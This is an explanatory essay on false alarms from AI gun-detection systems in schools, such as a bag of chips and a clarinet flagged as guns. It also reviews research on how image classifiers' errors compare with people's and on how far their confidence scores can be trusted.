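In October 2025, Omnilert told CBS News that the system had "operated as designed", and the district's superintendent said that the program had done what it was supposed to do by sending an alert for people to check. After the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised to the students and said that the incident should not have happened, but it still presented the two-minute cancellation as proof that human review works. The district declined to comment on the lawsuit, but told TMZ (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*) that it uses Omnilert in all its schools as part of a wider approach to safety.

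If the software's job is only to pass on anything that might be a gun, then even a large number of false alerts would not be a malfunction. That is a weak standard for a product that schools buy to find guns. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes a stronger claim by Omnilert, that its software "distinguishes guns from inert objects such as cell phones, hand tools, common office objects". The defence is more convincing about who caused the police response. The district's reviewers caught the error, and the harm followed because the alert stayed on other people's phones after it was cancelled.

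### The clarinet in Florida

A false alarm in December 2025 went through a different sequence of checks. Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into a "code red" lockdown after a detection system flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the system came from ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company that trains its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm. When the software finds a possible weapon, it sends the footage to analysts at the company's monitoring centre, who must confirm the detection before anyone alerts the school or the police.

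The lockdown therefore suggests that at least one analyst took the clarinet for a gun, or did not rule it out. Jacobs does not report the analysts' reasons. The principal asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon", which suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like one. If so, the analysts and the software may both have been responding to the student's pose.

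Reviewers also have little time and little to compare each image with. A ZeroEyes spokesperson told the magazine Undark, for the article *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, that analysts' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun, which protects students' privacy. As a result, every picture the analysts see comes with the suggestion that it shows a gun. According to Undark, the whole process, from capturing the image to sending officers, is said to take less than five seconds.

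Kenwood had a similar check by the vendor, and it also failed to stop the alert. If Omnilert's team reviews every alert before forwarding it, then the thousands that reached Baltimore County's staff had already passed a human check, and more than 99% of them still did not need to go to the police. In that case, a reviewer's approval was weak evidence that an alert involved a real threat. This does not show how good the reviewers are, because they may have filtered out many other alerts.

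### Why most gun alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alerts if guns are rare enough. Suppose, as a made-up example, that cameras record 100 million sightings of people in schools and that 100 of them show a gun. If the detector finds every gun but wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other sightings, it will send 100 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts will be true.

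In general, the share of alerts that are true is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of sightings that show a gun, d is the share of guns that the detector finds, and f is the share of sightings without a gun that it flags by mistake. The table keeps p at one in a million and d at 100%, and changes only f.

| Sightings without a gun that the detector flags | False alerts per 100 million sightings | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
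|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 10 | 100 | 91% |

The inspector's figure of less than 1% would fit the first row, but we can't use it to work out how accurate Omnilert's software is, because nobody knows how often guns appear on the district's cameras. If guns were ten times rarer, the second row would also give about 1%.

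Engel told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. Across the 9,500 cameras that the inspector counted, that would be about one false alarm per camera every two years. Someone watching a single camera might be impressed by how rarely the software raises a false alarm, but the safety department would get one every two hours. Engel's figure is a claim by one side in a lawsuit, though it is roughly consistent with the "thousands of alerts" since 2023.

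Walk-through scanners from another company, Evolv, have the same problem at a much higher alert rate. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that 27 high schools in the city of Baltimore, a separate district, scan 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30% (some 4,200 a day) set off an alert. Things like laptops and drink containers caused nearly all of these alerts. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next.

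A stricter alert threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more guns. If a higher threshold in the invented example cut false alerts from 1,000 to 100 but also halved the number of guns detected, one alert in three would be true and 50 guns would go unnoticed. Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm to reviewers because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* describes a lawsuit against the company over a fatal shooting in Nashville in January 2025, in which Omnilert's system did not detect the gun. Omnilert says the weapon was not visible to the cameras running its software. If so, no threshold would have helped.

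Rarity also changes what a confidence of 90% means. If a detector is calibrated on a test collection in which half the pictures show a gun, nine in ten of the pictures it scores at 90% will show one. In a school where one sighting in a million shows a gun, the chance of a gun at the same score would be only about nine in a million, assuming that pictures with and without guns get the same range of scores in both places. For an even chance of a real gun, the detector's confidence on the test collection would have to be 99.9999%. The reports on the lawsuit do not explain how Omnilert calculates its score, so it may already allow for how rare guns are. If it does, and the score was calibrated, nine in ten alerts at 90% should involve a gun, which is hard to reconcile with the inspector's figure.

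The usual remedy is to add a human reviewer. In the first example, a reviewer who passed every real gun and rejected 90% of the false alerts would leave 100 true alerts and 100 false ones. But the reviewer would see ten harmless pictures for each gun, and in Baltimore County the ratio is apparently closer to a hundred or more. Researchers have tested in experiments how well people check a classifier's labels under such conditions.

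### How gun-like the picture looked

Judging whether the Kenwood alert was a confident error on an easy image requires knowing the detector's confidence, its threshold for sending an alert, and how people without prior knowledge would read the frame. The students allege a confidence of 90%, which Omnilert has not publicly confirmed. The threshold is not public. A confidence of 90% would be ordinary for an alert if the threshold were 85%, but unusually high if it were 30%.

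Omnilert and Allen disagree about whether the object in the frame looks like a gun, and both have an obvious interest in the answer. Omnilert's spokesman told The Banner that "it still looks like to most people like one", even to viewers who know that it is not a gun, but he declined to share the image, citing the company's privacy policy. Allen, who was shown the image by the police, said that it looked like a bag of chips and in no way like a gun.

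The people who judged the image that evening also disagreed. Omnilert's team took the object for a gun within seconds, while the three officials decided within two minutes that there was no weapon. The principal enlarged the picture and still reported it. This resembles the results for objects in unusual poses, which people often misread at a glance but recognised with more time. But Omnilert also sent the district a short video, so the officials may have had better evidence as well as more time. The principal watched the video too, and may have relied more on the alert than on what the video showed.

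None of them were neutral viewers, because they all knew that software had flagged a gun. A fair test would mix the frame with ordinary pictures from school cameras, show them to people who know nothing about the case, and ask what each student is holding. Mayo and colleagues did roughly this with household objects, and the test needs only the image. If most viewers said "gun" at first, the software made a mistake that people make too. If they said "chips", the alert would be closer to the errors models make on ImageNet-A.

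So far, Kenwood is weak evidence for a kind of error that people do not make, and the clarinet case is weaker still, because trained analysts apparently made the same mistake. Both cases became public because a lockdown or an armed search followed, which could happen only if someone believed the alert. A reviewer would normally cancel an absurd alert, such as one on a mop or a shadow. The thousands of alerts that Baltimore County's staff dismissed would therefore be a better place to look for errors unlike human ones than the single alert that went wrong. Undark quotes Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, as saying that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world.

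## Whether models and people fail on the same images

One false alert is not enough to tell whether models make the same mistakes as people, because people also misread images, as some of the reviewers at Kenwood did. Researchers therefore show the same images to people and models and compare which ones each gets wrong.

### Error consistency

Counting the images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong is not enough, because two observers who are usually right will agree on most images by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure they called error consistency. An observer can be a person or a network. Suppose that observer A is right on a share p of the images and observer B on a share q. If their errors are unrelated, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be

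c_exp = p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If c_obs is the share on which they actually agree in this sense, error consistency is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A kappa of 1 means that both observers err on exactly the same images, and a kappa of 0 means that their errors overlap only as much as would be expected by chance. For two observers who are each right on 90% of images, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they agree on 86%, kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. The table shows this example for 100 images.

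| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement on 86 images | 83 | 14 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Identical errors | 90 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

At a kappa of 0.22, the observers share three of their ten errors, compared with one by chance.

The formula uses only whether each answer is right, so if a person labels a blurred cat a dog and a network labels it a keyboard, they count as agreeing. An error at 30% confidence also counts as much as one at 99%.

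Kappa becomes hard to interpret as accuracy nears 100%, because it can depend on a single image. If two observers each get one of 100 images wrong, kappa is 1 if they miss the same image and −0.01 if they miss different ones. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) add in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that the few errors people still make at that level come largely from lapses of attention and slips of the hand.

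Another problem is that unequal accuracy limits kappa. A model that is right on every image has a kappa of 0 with anyone who makes mistakes. If a model is right on 95% of images and a person on 70%, kappa cannot exceed 0.22, even if the person missed every image that the model missed. Researchers therefore mostly use altered images, on which people and models both make many errors. As a result, much of the evidence comes from images that people sometimes get wrong, although this literature began with a puzzle about images that people find easy.

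### Networks that err alike

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann reused the images and human answers from the cue-conflict experiment, including the silhouettes and line drawings. They added ordinary ImageNet photographs that two people had labelled, and compared the human answers with those of sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. AlexNet, the oldest network, had a slightly higher kappa with people, at 0.080. With these kappas, if every person and model were right on 75 of 100 images, a second person would miss about 12 of the 25 images that the first person got wrong. ResNet-50 would miss seven or eight of them, and about six would be expected by chance.

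Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made errors more like people's on the silhouettes, but not on the cue-conflict images or the line drawings. On ordinary photographs their errors were less like people's, but that result comes from only two people, and accuracy was around 96%, where kappa is unreliable.

On all three sets of altered images, the networks' errors matched one another's more closely than people's errors did. The closest match, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in both depth and wiring. A second network of this kind is therefore a poor check on the first, and Geirhos and colleagues note that combining such networks may help less than their makers hope.

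They concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. A lack of shared errors is evidence of different methods, but shared errors would not prove a shared method, since two sorting programs can use different methods and produce identical lists. Part of the result on the cue-conflict images may only restate the networks' low shape bias. If the shape counts as the correct answer, a network that prefers texture will be wrong on many images that people get right. But kappa was also close to zero on the line drawings, which have no competing texture.

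### Seventeen sets of altered images

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger comparison, between 52 models and 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers in a darkened laboratory. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the viewer chose one of 16 categories. The 17 sets of images included sketches, repainted photographs and pictures with added noise, low contrast or rotation. The models differed in design and training task, and their training sets ranged from about one million images to nearly one billion.

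The best models were at least as accurate as people on most of the sets, but they often got different images wrong. Most models made much the same errors as each other, whatever their design or training task. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), models trained on larger collections made errors more like people's. On the sketches, the errors of CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, and of standard convolutional models trained on 940 million images were much closer to people's. Some models there had more errors in common with people than with standard networks, which had not happened before. On the other twelve sets, the gap between models' and people's errors remained large, and it was no smaller for more accurate models.

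A bigger training set was not enough to make a model err like people. EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra images, was far more accurate than people, but its errors had very little in common with theirs. Another network had labeled its extra images, whereas CLIP's training images came with text from the web. To test whether better labels made the difference, the researchers used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This network was no more robust to distortions than an ordinary ResNet-50.

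The twelve disappointing sets were those on which models were more accurate than people, and unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can be. This limit probably explains little of the gap, however. Wolff and colleagues report average accuracies of 72% for people and 78% for a large CLIP model on the 17 sets, and at those values kappa could still reach about 0.84. The limit would matter only if the accuracies of people and models differ much more on particular sets.

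Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models resemble each other because they learn the same shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training photographs but may not do so elsewhere, such as snow as a sign of a shovel. If this is right, two copies of one network trained on very different sets of images should share fewer errors than two very different networks trained on the same images. ResNet-50 should also share more errors with a vision transformer, which can learn the same shortcuts, than with BagNet-9, which can use only tiny squares of the picture. The researchers report evidence for both predictions but leave open why the training set matters more than anything else they varied.

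### Photographs that all networks get right or wrong

Shared errors could also come from the test images. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2022), in *Trivial or Impossible*, trained 13 variants of a small ResNet, changing one thing at a time, such as the design, the learning rate, the random starting weights or the order of the photographs. The kappa between the original and each variant was about 0.7, whatever they changed. All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If the photographs had been equally difficult and the errors unrelated, networks that were each right about 69% of the time would all have been right on fewer than 1% of the photographs.

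The pattern also appeared in eleven models that the researchers chose for their differences, among them CLIP, a vision transformer, a BagNet and a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs. At least ten of the eleven were right on 46.0% of the photographs, which the researchers call "trivial", and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%, which they call "impossible". Only the remaining 42.5% could reveal much difference between models.

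When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible photographs, kappa between models fell sharply, in many cases close to zero. They conclude that the spread of difficulty in the dataset had hidden real differences between the models, and point out that two models could still have agreed on the remaining photographs. However, the removal itself lowers kappa. If there were only two models, it would leave only the photographs on which they disagree. With eleven models the effect is weaker, but the near-zero values still exaggerate how independent the models are.

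Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs, one trivial and one impossible, and asked which would be easier for a neural network. People chose correctly 81.4% of the time, and the least successful participant reached 72%. None of them needed experience with machine learning.

In a follow-up, eight people described photographs from each group. Models averaged 64% accuracy on photographs with one clear main object and 37% on those without one. Accuracy was 61% where people found the presentation normal and 34% where they found it very odd. Wrong labels, which affect about 6% of ImageNet's test photographs, explained little of the pattern.

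So people can make sense of the failures that networks share on ordinary photographs. Many of these photographs are crowded or odd, and for some of them a single label is doubtful. But people only predicted which photographs would be hard for a network and did not have to name what was in them. Someone can expect a network to misclassify an upturned chair and still recognise it as a chair.

### Stranger distortions and newer models

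Blurred and noisy pictures are common on the web, so a model trained on billions of web images has already seen many of the distortions in older tests. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One builds the picture from tiles of other photographs, and another covers it with up to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs. Nineteen people labelled 11,400 of these images, with 2.5 seconds to look at each, and the researchers compared the people with 58 models.

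The best model was right on 67.5% of the images, the best person on 55.2% and the average person on 47.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Kappa between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to a caption in the paper, but from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text. Li and colleagues conclude that newer models have gained accuracy without becoming more like people. This is hard to judge because only one person saw each image, so there is no kappa between two people for comparison. People might reach no more than 0.45 with each other on such images.

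Models did especially well when patches or shapes covered the object. Some could still name the object when patches hid about 92% of it, the highest setting. Li and colleagues suspect that these models use the remaining background, which they call a super-human strategy, but they did not test this directly. When they trained a vision transformer on the same distortions, its accuracy on the patch-covered images rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, compared with 35.7% for the best person. These images therefore contain information that a network can use and people do not.

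Wolff and colleagues looked at whether people see less of a picture than a model does. The eye blurs fine detail, and a 200-millisecond glance loses still more of it. They blurred the 17 image sets from 2021 with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure. They did not change the model, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion images.

| | Kappa with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
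|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| CLIP model, original images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP model, images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP model, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap between the model and people. Wolff and colleagues chose the blur strength using the same images and answers on which they report the result, which would tend to inflate the result. But they also built a filter from measurements of human contrast sensitivity published in 1979, and it raised kappa to 0.365 without being fitted to the answers.

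The result also changes the explanation of Imagen's shape bias. Jaini and colleagues had suspected that the bias came from the noise in Imagen's training, but Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it. Shrinking CLIP's images to the same size produced most of the effect. A ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% on blurred images with no extra training, slightly more than the 78% that Jaini and colleagues got by training and testing a ResNet-50 with noise.

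Beyond a certain point, raising a model's accuracy limits how closely its errors can match people's. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible kappa with the people in this test is 0.674, for a hypothetical model with an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy rises from there towards 100%, the highest possible kappa falls to zero, so a low kappa in a very accurate model need not be a defect.

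Such averages also mix slightly altered pictures with ones that nobody can recognize. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) addressed this by sorting the graded distortions from the 2021 data by how far each lowered people's accuracy. They converted accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 100%, subtracted the value for undistorted images, and divided the result by the spread among people on those images. If people were 95% right on undistorted images and 80% right on distorted ones, and the spread was 0.5 on this scale, the score would be about −3.1. The scores fell into four groups. Xu and colleagues left the hardest group out of the comparison because people were guessing.

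Under mild distortion, convolutional networks made errors more like people's than vision transformers did. Under strong distortion, the transformers' errors were more like people's, and for blur and noise the convolutional networks' kappa with people fell nearly to zero. Models trained on images and text, such as CLIP and BLIP, were the most consistently close to people. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Each condition had only four human participants, so the measure of agreement between people is rough. The model families also differ in training data as well as design.

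Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers who both get an image wrong choose the same wrong label, which kappa ignores. Mild distortions often led several people to the same wrong answer, and some models came close to people on this measure, so some of the same cues misled both these models and people.

Observers can also confuse two categories more often in one direction than the other. People may mistake wolves for dogs slightly more often than dogs for wolves, while a network might label many distorted birds "airplane" but almost never label distorted airplanes "bird". In 2026, *Directional Confusions Reveal Inductive Bias Through Rate–Distortion Geometry* reported that, across 12 types of distortion, people show many weak imbalances and networks show fewer but much stronger ones. Training networks to be more robust reduced the overall imbalance but did not make its pattern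 human. Two observers could differ in this way even if they had the same accuracy and a high kappa.

### A decade of image descriptions

In all of these comparisons, each answer is one of 16 labels. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, instead compared one-sentence descriptions of 200 pictures. Half were film frames showing complex social behaviour, and half were from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The researchers tested nine models from 2017 to 2025, the latest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Twenty people described each picture, and another group voted for the best description, which served as the reference.

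The older models described the film frames much worse than even the lowest-ranked people. The newer ones did about as well as the highest-ranked people and had almost stopped overlooking objects, misnaming them, inventing them or leaving out things that mattered. Their remaining kind of error was relying on different parts of the picture than people do. To detect it, the researchers blacked out a third of the picture in each of three positions and measured how much each description changed. A model counted as relying on different regions if, for example, its description changed most when the right side was hidden, while people's changed most when the left side was hidden.

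This is good evidence that newer models rarely make absurd mistakes about ordinary scenes. The test for reliance on regions is weaker, because each picture provides only three measurements for calculating a correlation. The task was also lenient, because the prompt asked the newer models for a best guess at what was happening and told them to leave out objects that did not help explain the scene. A model could therefore describe a man walking his dog well and still miscount the dog's legs.

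### The argument for a lasting difference

Some of these findings support the view that errors unlike human ones will persist. The argument can be set out as follows.

1. Observers who recognise objects in the same way tend to fail on the same images.
2. Models and people share fewer errors than two people do, even when the models are as accurate as people.
3. So models rely partly on features that people do not use.
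4. This has remained true through changes in design and training task and a nearly thousandfold increase in training images.
5. Training rewards any feature that predicts the right answer, whether or not people use it.
6. So there will continue to be images that are easy for people but on which a model's features lead it to a wrong answer.

The 2020 and 2021 studies strongly support the claim that models and people share fewer errors, and Xu and colleagues found the same at matched levels of difficulty. Results on LAION-C support the claim that models use different features from people, since models there name objects that people can hardly see.

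The step to the conclusion is much weaker. Using different features can make a model right where people are wrong, and kappa does not distinguish this from the reverse. Suppose that a person is right on 70% of images, a model is right on 95%, and their errors are unrelated. Kappa is then 0. In 100 images, there would be only three or four that the person gets right and the model gets wrong, and 28 or 29 that the model gets right and the person gets wrong. If the model improved to 99%, kappa would still be 0, but the model's errors on images the person gets right would nearly disappear.

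Tests in which people are nearly always right support the conclusion better. The five-legged animals are one example, and ActiveVision is a stronger one because the models it tested were among the best of mid-2026. Models fail on these images, which people find easy, but the tasks involve counting and tracing more than naming an object.

### The argument from data, training and tests

The opposing argument treats the same errors as products of particular datasets and experiments.

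1. Networks trained on the same photographs share most of their errors, almost regardless of their design.
2. Copies of one network trained on very different images share far fewer.
3. So the errors depend more on the training images than on the design.
4. Larger and more varied training sets have removed many of the errors that seemed strangest.
5. Part of the remaining difference comes from the tests, which use filtered or ambiguous pictures, or compare a model that has the whole image with a person who has a fifth of a second.
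6. So the errors should go on shrinking as datasets, training methods and tests improve.

Meding and colleagues and the 2021 study support the first three claims with direct experiments that changed one factor while holding others fixed. The steep rise in accuracy on ImageNet-A supports the claim about larger training sets, although those sets may overlap with the test. Blurring the images made a model's errors more like people's without changing the model, which supports the claim about the tests.

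This does not mean that the errors will keep shrinking. More data made models' errors more like people's on only five of the 17 sets, and EfficientNet-L2 became much more accurate without its errors becoming more like people's. Anyone making this argument also has to say which data would remove a given error. More photographs of ordinary dogs would be unlikely to help a model count the legs of a five-legged dog, and might make it more likely to answer four. A program can generate any number of images of tangled ropes, but training on them might help only with tangled ropes. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained a model on odd poses, for example, it improved only on the objects in the training pictures.

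The two sides therefore disagree most clearly about new tests. If the errors come from gaps in the data, a model trained broadly enough should do well on kinds of image it wasn't prepared for. If they come from training that rewards any useful feature, each new kind of test should expose new failures, even in models that do well on the old ones. LAION-C supports the data explanation, since models beat people on distortions designed to be unfamiliar. ActiveVision supports the other explanation, but it was the first test of its kind, and scores on ImageNet-A were just as poor when that set was new.

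### Brain recordings and newer models

Some researchers judge how humanlike a model is by its resemblance to the brain. The benchmark Brain-Score ranks models partly by how well their internal responses predict the firing of neurons in primates looking at the same pictures. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops inspired by the brain, had the best score when its makers introduced it in 2019, and they called it the best current model of the brain's object-recognition pathway.

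Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that CORnet-S erred like an ordinary ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images. Its error consistency (kappa) with people was 0.066, against 0.068 for ResNet-50, while its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Across models, they found at most a weak relation between the Brain-Score measures and error consistency. CORnet-S had done well on an earlier comparison of behavioural errors, so how closely its errors match people's depends partly on the measure of behaviour used.

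This result is some evidence against the idea that a brain-like design will remove the strange errors. It fits the argument from data well, because both networks learned from ImageNet. It is also compatible with a lasting difference, since training pushed both networks to use any feature that worked.

Newer results on behaviour are harder to explain if models see in a fundamentally different way from people. A simple blur raises a CLIP model's kappa with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. The 3D-shape models that Bonnen and colleagues tested reached human-level accuracy, and people can pick out the photographs that networks get wrong. The most natural explanation is that much of what makes a picture difficult is the same for models and people, and the rest differs.

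Anyone who blames the data has to explain three findings. No model that Xu and colleagues tested agreed with people as closely as people agree with each other. Models trained for robustness still differ from people in which category they tend to mistake for which. And models that describe scenes as well as people still sometimes rely on different parts of the picture than people do.

Nobody has yet established whether the changes that make a model's errors more like people's also make the model more like the brain. Wolff and colleagues did not test this for their blurred images because the Brain-Score benchmark pads each picture with grey to a standard size, which shrinks the picture and interferes with the blur. The right amount of blur may also differ between brain recordings, since experimenters showed the pictures to the animals for different lengths of time.

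## How far a high confidence score can be trusted

People who use a classifier often accept its high-confidence labels and check only the rest. This is safe if few of the accepted labels are wrong, which depends on how well the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy on the images it is used on. It also matters whether something else, such as a second model or a person, can catch the confident errors.

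### Correcting overconfidence with one number

Besides finding that the networks of the 2010s were overconfident, Guo and colleagues tested ways to correct them after training. The simplest, temperature scaling, divides every class score by the same number T before the softmax step:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀ / T)).

A T above 1 lowers the confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The researchers choose the T that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall on labelled images that the network did not train on. If one of 1,000 classes leads each of the others by 15 points, its confidence is 99.97%. With T = 1.5, the lead shrinks to 10 points and the confidence falls to 96%. The leading class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

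| Network | Photographs | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| ResNet-50 | 200 species of birds | 9.19% | 1.85% |

More flexible corrections did no better. Matrix scaling learns a weight for every pair of classes, or more than 10,000 numbers for CIFAR-100. It fitted the 5,000 available images too closely and raised ResNet-110's ECE to 25.49%. A correction with one number per class ended up almost the same as temperature scaling. These networks' scores therefore seem to be inflated by roughly the same factor for every class.

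Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every image, so it cannot single out a confident error. If a wrongly labelled stingray and a correctly labelled dog have the same scores before the correction, they have the same confidence after it. With only two classes, the correction does not change the order of the images by confidence, so a suitably adjusted threshold would accept exactly the same ones. Guo and colleagues also assume that the images used to choose the temperature come from the same source as those the network will later label.

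### Calibration when the images change

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to the test photographs of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and compared plain networks, temperature scaling and several methods that combine multiple predictions. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew. With temperature scaling, ECE stayed low for weak distortions but rose sharply for strong ones. Temperature scaling was still better than no correction on the photographs, but worse on advertising data with scrambled entries.

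An ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks, did best under strong distortion. Ovadia and colleagues used ten copies of a network with different random starting weights and found that five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve calibration in the same way, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

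Another method, which replaces fixed weights with probability distributions, did best on handwritten digits that the researchers had rotated or shifted sideways. It was the least accurate on ordinary digits but made far fewer confident errors on the altered ones. The researchers had difficulty getting it to work on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer classifiers, including vision transformers, were better calibrated than earlier ones, including on changed images. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) reported a similar result from a smaller test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A vision transformer had a lower calibration error than a ResNet at every brightness tested, from 50% darker to 50% brighter.

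Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that some later networks are underconfident. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet photographs but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer.

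This underconfidence made the newer networks look better on changed images. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of test photographs, the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-A, the older networks' calibration became much worse and the newer ones' stayed about the same. ImageNet-A exaggerates the difference because its photographs were chosen for being ones ResNet-50 got wrong, but ImageNet-V2's photographs were not chosen that way.

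A network can become better calibrated as its accuracy falls. Suppose it classifies 85% of clean photographs correctly with an average confidence of 76%, which is nine points too low. On blurred photographs its accuracy falls to 75% and its confidence to 72%, which is only three points too low. If someone had first raised its confidence on clean photographs to 85% to match its accuracy, its confidence on blurred ones might be 81%. That would be six points too high, and overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence.

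Hekler and colleagues measured this effect in EVA, another recent network. At the two highest levels of distortion, temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. Corrections designed for changed images can do better. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a LeNet labelling digits from an unfamiliar collection had a class-by-class calibration error of 5.41%. Temperature scaling lowered it to 5.18%, while the paper's own method lowered it to 1.66%.

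Results on web photographs may not carry over to other kinds of image. Hekler and colleagues also trained networks on four medical collections, which included X-rays, ultrasound images and photographs of skin. Both old and new convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on all four. A hospital therefore has to measure a network's calibration on the hospital's own images and cannot rely on its calibration on ImageNet.

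Vision-language models can also misread a picture and then reason correctly from the misreading. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidence scores for its description of the picture and for its reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab / (a + b), which stays closer to the lower score than an ordinary average does. Scores of 95% for the reasoning and 30% for the description give an overall confidence of 46%, compared with an average of 62.5%.

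This helps only if the model's confidence in its description falls when the description is wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the method lowered ECE but did not tie the stated confidence more closely to what the model had written. They tested the description, the reasoning and the final answer separately in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and confidence depended least on the quality of the description, whichever training method they used. Such a model could therefore be well calibrated on average and still give high confidence to an answer based on something that isn't in the picture.

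### Accepting only confident answers

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and a person handles the other images. Coverage is the share of images that the model answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

Suppose a classifier labels 100,000 ordinary photographs and 100 photographs of stingrays lying on a beach. Its training photographs showed stingrays in water, so it labels most of the beach photographs "volcano" with very high confidence. These figures are invented.

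| | Images | Answered at 99% or more | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 100,000 | 80,000 | 160 | 0.2% |
| Stingrays on a beach | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100% |
| All | 100,100 | 80,090 | 250 | 0.3% |

The classifier answers 80% of the images and is right on 99.7% of those, which is better than its 99% confidence threshold suggests. If its average confidence on the accepted images is also 99.7%, it is well calibrated on them as a whole. But every accepted stingray has the wrong label, and the person who checks the 20,010 referred images sees only ten of the stingrays.

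A higher threshold could hide the problem further. If a threshold of 99.9% accepted 80 misclassified stingrays and 60,000 ordinary photographs, 30 of them misclassified, the overall error rate would fall from 0.31% to 0.18%. But the stingrays' share of errors would rise from 36% to 73%.

Checking a random sample of the accepted labels can also easily miss errors in rare groups. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one stingray on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. Someone who checks 300 randomly chosen accepted labels and finds no mistakes can be about 95% sure that the overall error rate is below 1%. To say the same about stingrays on beaches, they would need to check 300 accepted photographs of them, and they would have to know that the group matters before they could collect those.

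### Other signals that an answer may be wrong

Since the confidence score cannot reveal this group, a user needs some other signal. One option is to look for images unlike the training photographs. A simple measure is the entropy of the probabilities,

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … ),

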